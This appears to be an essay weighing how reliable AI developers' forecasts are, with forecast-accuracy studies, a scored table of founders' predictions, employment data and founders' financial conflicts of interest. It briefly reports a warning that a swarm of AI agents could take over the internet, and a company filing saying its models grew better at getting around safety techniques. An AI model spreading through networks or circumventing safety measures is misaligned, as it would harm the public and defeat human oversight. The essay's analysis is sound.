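Biologists had more control over their technology 30 years later. By the early 1970s they could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks.

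About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. In their published statement, they sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level of risk with a level of containment. The precautions included physical barriers, such as special cabinets and sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The scientists also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into binding rules for the work it paid for.

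No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA research. In 1979 scientists reported that a mouse virus was far less infectious after they put its DNA into bacteria than in its natural form, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules over the next few years. The early fears were probably exaggerated. But the scientists who raised them had said they didn't know how large the risk was, and the pause in research gave them time to design tests and safer bacteria. Outsiders couldn't have designed these nearly as well, and probably wouldn't have noticed the problem as early.

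The scientists were much less successful with everything else. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the main agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents. The Soviet Union was secretly building a large biological weapons program at the time, and later used genetic engineering in it. Genentech, the first big company based on the new technique, started in 1976. When genetically modified food became a political issue in Europe in the 1990s, many of the arguments were about corporate power, labelling and what people were willing to eat, which safer laboratories could not have resolved.

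Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried another approach the next year, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this research, by appointing a panel of residents who weren't experts in the field. The panel questioned scientists on both sides for months, then recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra precautions. So laypeople could judge the risk once the scientists had explained it to them.

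AI founders can learn from Asilomar that builders can pause their work, agree on precautions and resume. But the biologists were a small group who mostly depended on public money, so funders could enforce the rules by withholding grants. Frontier AI developers have investors who expect a return, and nobody can stop their work that way.

### Scoring forecasts systematically

People remember Edison's and Szilard's predictions because they were strikingly wrong or right, so we can't use stories like theirs to estimate how often inventors are right. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* criticizes most arguments about long-range forecasting for relying on such examples, with believers listing a few predictions that came true and skeptics listing a few that failed badly.

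Stories about bad predictions also tend to get neater as people repeat them. American Heritage, drawing on a book of experts' mistakes, quotes Edison as saying that his phonograph was "not of any commercial value". He may have said this, but in 1878 he published a whole article about its uses. The magazine also says that William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down the chance to buy Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 in 1876. People remember Orton's decision because the telephone succeeded, and they rarely remember executives who sensibly turned down inventions that failed.

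A fairer test scores every forecast in a set, including the forgotten ones. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had eight experts rate them for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) looked at which features of a forecast made it more likely to come true. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020 and asked ten senior Army scientists to judge them.

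| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Average rating of "good" or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | 1 to 10 | Happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | 11 or more | Happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
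| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20 to 30 | A working system existed, with partial credit | 76% |

The accuracy figures differ so much mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so an event predicted in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti only asked whether the technology existed by 2020 in any developed country, even as an experiment. They deliberately ignored whether armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on wars and politics, which they thought should be forecast separately. They therefore left out the kind of thing AI founders try to predict when they talk about jobs and democracy. They also didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

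Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, but fewer than half of the 100 forecasts on it came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant something weaker, but points out that they separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds of up to five to one in favor. Five to one is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the 100 main forecasts were likelier than that.

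Forecasts about computing have been much more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were correct, against less than half in other fields. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about technologies for collecting and processing information scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and armor scored 0.65. Albright's explanation was that computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper, a trend already visible in 1967. AI developers also extrapolate from steady trends when they use scaling laws, so this record is good evidence for taking their forecasts of capability seriously.

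One of Kahn and Wiener's four best forecasts was "pervasive business use of computers", which is partly about how people behave. Forecasters can therefore sometimes predict that people will adopt something useful. But someone who knew in 1967 that every business would use computers could still have had no idea which jobs would disappear or whether wages would rise. Their four worst forecasts included human hibernation, which biologists never achieved, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The explosives worked well enough. The American government blew a crater about 100 meters deep in the Nevada desert with one in 1962, but people didn't want the fallout, and the program ended in the 1970s.

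These percentages can mislead, because a forecaster can score well by predicting easy things, as Open Philanthropy points out, and most studies have no simple method to compare the experts with. Many old forecasts are also too vague to score. Someone predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying what counted as reliable. Kott and Perconti describe one long-range study where a comparison is possible. In 1981 researchers wrote 18 scenarios about mental health care, expecting half to happen and half not to, and 13 of the 18 predictions were right by 2011. Someone flipping a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about one time in 20.

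### Specialists and other well-informed people

None of these studies compared people who worked on a subject with intelligent people who didn't. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for politics and economics in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), using roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. The experts did better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and Tetlock and colleagues have since corrected the common claim that he found otherwise. But the experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields forecasting outside their own subject. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, policy and the economy.

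Some of the forecasts in that project were for 25 years ahead and came due only in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored two sets of them, one on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and one on which countries' borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators on the study, calls the specialists' success at forecasting up to 25 years ahead the surprise finding.

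The difference may exist because building a bomb takes years of work and visible equipment. A specialist who understands enriched uranium and has seen satellite photographs of a country's reactors can rule out some outcomes. Borders can change when a government collapses or a movement suddenly becomes popular, and specialists have no comparable equipment to observe.

The evidence is thin, though. Tetlock and colleagues say that the samples were small, the forecasters were rushed and the measure of expertise was crude. The specialists' advantage also depended on luck. It grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. The specialists had studied proliferation but had not built bombs, so the study supports deferring to proliferation experts more than to inventors.

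### Mechanisms and reactions

Technical knowledge seems to help most when a danger follows from a mechanism that the expert understands, with few human decisions in between. The Franck committee could predict a Soviet bomb from known physics, likely uranium deposits and one easy assumption about what the Soviet government wanted. Technical knowledge also helps when a technology has been improving steadily for years. It helps much less when the result depends on what millions of employers, voters or customers decide, as it did in Wiener's case.

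Experts get physical predictions wrong as well as social ones. The hibernation forecast was purely biological and failed, and Asilomar's scientists seem to have overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA even though they understood DNA better than anyone. In both cases people were reasoning about something nobody had yet done. AI developers have the same problem with systems much more capable than today's, even before they try to predict social effects.

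Warnings can also change what happens. If a government tightens security because of a warning and nothing goes wrong, the warning may still have been right. Forecasts of job losses could have a similar effect if students avoid the careers that founders say are doomed or governments pay companies to keep staff. This makes it harder to score the founders fairly. Unlike an astronomer predicting an eclipse, someone making a social forecast also has to predict how people will respond to it, which makes the forecast harder to get right.

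The founders' predictions therefore deserve quite different amounts of trust. Developers working with biologists can test whether a model gives useful help to someone making a pathogen. They can also watch a model break into a computer, although the damage from a large attack would depend on how well other people defended themselves. They know about one part of the jobs problem. Amodei's hope that AI will help liberal democracy win for good looks a lot like the Wright brothers' hope for the airplane. Even if he is right about what the technology will be able to do, his hope also depends on governments responding as he expects.

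## How well AI developers' forecasts have held up

In the past two years, AI founders have made enough predictions with dates attached for outsiders to start scoring them. To limit the bias from critics remembering embarrassing misses and companies remembering hits, this section counts a forecast only if the head of a frontier developer made it in public, said when it should come true, and described something outsiders could check at least roughly.

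Counting only forecasts that were recorded in advance and had a deadline leaves out some claims that would make the founders look good. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei recalled that in 2019 he and his colleagues had expected AI models to be earning billions of dollars and helping people write code within five years. He may be remembering correctly, but he gave this account after the forecast had come true. The rule also leaves out Altman's prediction of "massive prosperity", which has no deadline.

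Many of the forecasts below appear in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that runs large forecasting studies. Murphy and colleagues picked the quotations to show how aggressive the founders' predictions were, so the founders may sound bolder here than they usually do.

| Date | Kind | Forecast | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
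|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | Capability | Musk: AI is "increasingly likely" to be smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dec 2024 | Capability | Musk: AI will be smarter than all people combined (a chance of "~100%") | 2030 | Open |
| Jan 2025 | Capability | Hassabis: Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians are close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem | July 2026 | Missed, but OpenAI solved the same problem in September 2026 |
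| Jan 2025 | Capability | Amodei: AI will be better than almost all people at almost everything | End of 2027 | Open |
| Jan 2025 | Capability | Altman: AGI will "probably" arrive during Trump's term | January 2029 | Open |
| Mar 2025 | Capability | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed (about 50% at Anthropic that October) |
| Mar 2025 | Capability | Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Roughly met at Anthropic |
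| Mar 2025 | Capability | Amodei: Claude may become able to help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction | End of 2025 | Roughly met |
| Mar 2025 | Capability | Amodei: AI will match Nobel Prize winners in many fields (70 to 80% confident) | March 2029 | Open |
| Aug 2025 | Capability | Hassabis: AGI will arrive "maybe in the next five to 10 years" | August 2035 | Open |
| Jan 2026 | Capability | Amodei: AI may handle most software work | January 2027 | Open |
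| Sep 2026 | Capability | Amodei: a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet | September 2027 | Open |
| May 2025 | Society | Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Open (no widespread job losses by June 2026) |
| Aug 2025 | Society | Musk: AI and robots will replace all jobs | 2030 | Open |

Only five of the fourteen forecasts have reached their deadlines, and all five are about AI capabilities. Three were wrong and two were roughly right. The founders' forecasts about society are not yet due, so nobody can tell from this list how accurate they are.

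Musk's forecast for 2025 was far off. In April 2026, the best AI could still reach 80% success only on software tasks that take a person up to about an hour and a half, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Many programmers can complete longer tasks.

Amodei's forecast about biological weapons held up better. In March 2025 he said that within the year Claude might be able to guide an unskilled person through work that would normally take a PhD in virology. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it had planned for such a model, because it could not rule out the danger. But Anthropic both made the forecast and judged whether it had come true.

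### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei's forecast about code is the best documented, because people started checking it as soon as the deadline passed. On 10 March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure.

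In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, assessed the forecast a little over seven months later. It interpreted the claim generously, as applying only to Anthropic. Based on public remarks and conversations with employees, it estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that engineers added to the company's shared projects, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every script that was run once and thrown away would have raised the share, but most people wouldn't take the forecast to include those.

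Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly. Journalists reported the first answer. Redwood's author found this more worrying than the missed deadline, since Anthropic wants the public to believe what it says about risk. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements.

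Amodei's miss was fairly small. Redwood's author had expected AI to take nine to fifteen months to reach 90% of code, and thought this view would have given what happened a little over twice the probability that Amodei's did. In January 2026, between ten and eleven months after Amodei's forecast, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, had said "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was now AI-generated. An outsider can't check how Cherny counted, and Redwood had judged an earlier employee's claim of 90% to be false. But if Cherny was even roughly right, Amodei's forecast was about four months too early for 90% and on time for "essentially all".

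This was still a forecast about one company, and Amodei had said "the code", which most listeners would take to mean code in general. An expert quoted by Murphy and colleagues called the forecast "a fantastic dud", taking it to cover coding in the whole United States.

### Dates for AGI, and the swarm

In January 2025 Amodei said at Davos that "we will have" systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Two months later he told the Council on Foreign Relations that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners were two, three or "maybe four" years away. He put his confidence at 70 or 80%, and said that if the technology stalled people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me". The Davos forecast can be judged at the end of 2027, but the looser one could fairly be read as giving him until March 2029.

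In August 2025, Hassabis predicted that AGI was five to ten years away, a later date than Amodei's. By October 2026, he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). It is sensible to move a forecast closer after a year of fast progress. But both men were running frontier developers in 2025 and their dates were years apart, so inside knowledge alone can't have determined their forecasts. They also define AGI differently, which will make it hard to judge whose forecast was more accurate.

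The warning about a swarm of AI agents is the most urgent forecast on the list and one of the hardest to score. Berkowitz reported it as a caution that rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Amodei called it a "worry" about what a swarm "could be capable" of, and his window of 6 to 12 months runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. If nothing happens by then, he could still have been right about what the agents were able to do. Scoring the forecast would require testing whether the best agents can spread through a sealed copy of a large network, and the companies would have to run most of those tests or let others run them. A large real attack would also show what the agents could do, but it would cause great harm.

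### Where the sceptics were too low

Founders have mostly expected AI capabilities sooner than they arrived, but many skeptics have expected them far later than they did. The clearest case is mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In June 2025 the institute's president said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the other six.

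On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents worked for 88 hours and sent each other almost five million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hassabis had hoped that Google DeepMind would solve this problem within "a year or year and a half" of January 2025. OpenAI's announcement came about two months after the end of that period.

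In August, Scientific American reported that the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was no closer to a solution than the week before (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). By October an AI had proved a weaker version, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, published a proof of the full hypothesis. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passed several proof checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

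Experts had thought this very unlikely to happen so soon. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* asked 277 of them when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts across many subjects, gave similar answers.

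Some of these numbers are low because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many respondents thought this ruled out the early dates whatever AI could do. The sceptics were also partly right about how AI does mathematics. One expert wrote that it could "apply known techniques" but couldn't do creative work, and the Navier–Stokes proof did build on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing. But the agents found the step those two had been missing, whereas the expert had predicted that any new results would be ones top mathematicians could get very easily.

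### A tournament and a panel

The mathematics forecasts fit a longer pattern. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By 2025 it could score 38 of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

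| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score,

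(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores about 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% about 0.84. Both groups would have done far better by flipping a coin.

The same experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about green energy. For 2024, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost about $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. On AI, the founders' faith in trends therefore looks better than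 most outsiders' caution, but the same confidence about carbon capture would have been badly wrong.

The tournament also showed almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. The data don't show that people who underestimated AI's test scores are also underestimating its dangers. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster, according to the Longterm Wiki.

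Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at AI companies. The survey also covers superforecasters and the public. Murphy and colleagues found that the experts expected much slower progress than the founders did. The panel's best-known figure, a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, is easy to misread because each expert was estimating how the panel would describe the world in 2030. The institute changed its wording after readers objected that this wasn't an ordinary probability.

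In April and May 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours at the time. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In the same survey, both groups thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive this century. If it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both medians are roughly 20 years later than the dates Amodei and Altman gave, though the panel used a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

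Experts' forecasts have moved closer to the founders' dates. In a series of large surveys of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The review leaves open whether researchers were learning from progress or, as forecasters often have, putting AGI 15 to 25 years away whatever the year.

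On the few questions where both have a record, founders predicted advances months too early and experts predicted them years too late. This supports listening to founders about capability. But anyone who always predicts fast progress would have done very well in 2026, and such a forecaster can seem reliable until progress slows. Founders may be forecasters of this kind, since people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to go and work at AI companies, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield (2025) in *Startups and academics clash*.

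Industry professionals on the panel predicted much the same things as economists and academic computer scientists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are fairly small, so modest differences could be hidden. But if working in the industry taught people to forecast AI better, they would presumably make different forecasts. Outsiders who took the trend seriously also did well. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers, had predicted AI's test scores for the end of 2025. On a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

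### Jobs

Geoffrey Hinton, who was working part-time at Google but never ran an AI company, made the closest thing to a finished social forecast by a prominent AI builder. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than they did within five years, though it might take ten. The ten years ended last month, and hospitals now use a lot of AI to read scans but also employ more radiologists. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Even if he was nearly right about image analysis, it didn't follow that training should stop, because radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and cheaper analysis can lead doctors to order more scans.

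The deadline for Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs is May 2030. The best early evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for American employers. The study follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

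They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. In the two most exposed groups their employment fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Had young people in exposed jobs kept pace with the rest, their employment would have stood at 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89. Since

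0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

it was about 19% lower than it would have been. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of firing the ones they had, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

The researchers don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. ADP's clients are also bigger than the typical employer, and the researchers left out firms that closed because they followed a fixed set of firms. But the gap persists when they exclude technology companies, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. Researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in Britain, according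 to a brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something besides AI was also reducing their hiring.

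Amodei was right to single out entry-level workers if AI is causing the fall in their employment. If employment of young Americans in exposed occupations kept falling at the average rate since November 2022, it would be about 22% lower by May 2030. That would be a serious loss for people starting their careers, but less than half of what he said could happen. For losses to reach the level he described, employers would have to cut jobs much faster from now on. This is possible because AI agents have improved greatly during 2026 and companies take time to reorganise around them.

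In 2025 the expert panel was far less pessimistic. Its median forecast was that US white-collar employment would grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of at least 4%. The experts also underestimated AI in mathematics, so their jobs forecast is limited evidence of what will happen. The forecasters in the Epoch AI review predicted most of the test scores quite well but made errors in both directions about social effects. They expected leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

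### From code to finished software

AI has advanced further into ordinary work in software than in other fields, so software offers early evidence of how far AI's capabilities translate into results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. At the 180% figure, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as before.

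Redwood's author had expected something like this. The author guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because people write a lot of code of little value when writing it is easy. A reader replied that a good company wouldn't accept such code into its shared projects, and that the gain should be at least fourfold. The new figures support the author's guess, although they cover programmers in general, and Anthropic's may be better at using AI.

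A founder's prediction that AI will write nearly all code can come true without companies releasing much more software or customers wanting what they release. The forecast about jobs depends on both of those things happening, along with several others.

### Developers disagree about recursive self-improvement

The same gap between code and results may explain a disagreement between the companies. In September 2026 Amodei named recursive self-improvement as the main reason for "drastically faster" progress since the summer, and said it was starting across the industry. The following month, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer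 or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

Both companies could be describing themselves accurately. As a hypothetical example, suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to improve a model, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. The total time falls to 73% of what it was (70% for everything else, plus 3% for coding), so progress speeds up by only about 37%. If AI also chose the experiments and interpreted the results, the gain would be much larger. Anthropic may have handed over more of this work than Google had, or its leaders may be crediting AI for improvements that had other causes.

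Google's own account then changed in an interview published on 29 November, in which Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A lot may have changed since the October report. He may also have been using the term more loosely, for any work in which AI helps to build AI, whereas the test in the report was whether the overall rate of progress had changed.

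Developers should have their greatest advantage over everyone else in predicting recursive self-improvement, so this disagreement is a reason not to rely on any one founder's forecast of it. The disagreement also affects how much to trust the dates in the table, since Amodei's warning about the swarm assumes that AI progress will keep accelerating. If Google's October report describes the rest of the industry well, that warning is probably too early, and so is his January forecast that AI would soon handle most software work.

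## What conflicts of interest do to the developers' testimony

Most of what AI founders say about danger has no deadline after which it can be checked, so people have to decide how far to believe the speaker, who may have billions of dollars at stake. A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias a person's judgement or statements, whether or not it does. The founders have several, and they could bias what the founders say in different directions.

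### Shares, votes and political money

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and raised about $93.5 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, valued each of the seven co-founders' holdings at about $20 billion the next day. Each had also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reported that the price was about 45% above $83 by 4 December, which made each founder's stake worth roughly $29 billion.

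Anthropic's researchers have a financial stake too. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees' options and other share awards were worth nearly $250 billion at the offer price. By one estimate, nearly all of the company's about 5,300 employees became millionaires on paper.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) points out that the pledge is voluntary and that they can revoke it. A founder who kept the pledge would still have almost $6 billion at December's price. The founders could also keep control through a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that companies make before selling shares. Each founder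 has a say in those votes as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the offering. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest can appoint most of the board, but founders and employees together can overrule it.

OpenAI needs money more urgently. In the third quarter of 2026, it reportedly took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he would still lose power and reputation if it failed.

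In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending on federal lobbying to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta, for example, spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

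Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million before the November elections. The money went to groups that don't disclose their donors and to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects three explanations that cynics give for why founders talk about danger: that they are advertising their product, distracting people from the harm AI already does, or seeking rules that shut out competitors.

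### Danger as advertising

A warning that AI could kill everyone can also serve as a sales pitch, because an AI that capable could presumably also do routine business tasks such as handling invoices. If founders give warnings mainly for this reason, we should expect other companies that profit from AI to give them too, and the warnings to become stronger when a company needs money.

Most of the largest sellers play down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, which has probably gained more from the AI boom than any other company, has compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. But "The Intelligence Age", which he published nine days before OpenAI closed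 a $6.6 billion funding round, didn't mention extinction. If warning of extinction were a sales pitch, he would have had good reason to keep doing it while raising money.

Much of what Anthropic told investors would also make poor advertising. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they were, and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. However, the warnings evidently didn't put investors off. Shareholders can also sue a company that hides a serious risk, so a prospectus is not a good test of why founders warn the public.

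The warnings may attract staff. In *Anthropic's 'anti-sell' S-1 on Businessweek Daily*, the columnist Dave Lee calls the filing an "anti-sell", meaning a pitch that puts off people who wouldn't fit and appeals to those the company wants to hire. That could help Anthropic compete for researchers. The warnings have worked badly as advertising to the general public. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who seem baffled that people took them at their word.

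Self-interest is a more plausible explanation for particular announcements than for the founders' warnings as a whole. A company that says its new model is too good at hacking for general release is also telling banks' security teams that it has the best tool. Both claims can be true, but readers should check what tests the company ran before believing either.

### Danger as a distraction

Critics such as Bender and Ball think talk of extinction takes attention away from lost jobs, copied artwork and the water and electricity that data centers use. If they are right, we would expect people who hear about extinction to worry less about those problems, and founders to avoid mentioning them.

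Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how different accounts of AI affect the public's worries in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, some participants read about catastrophic risks from AI and others read about its present harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

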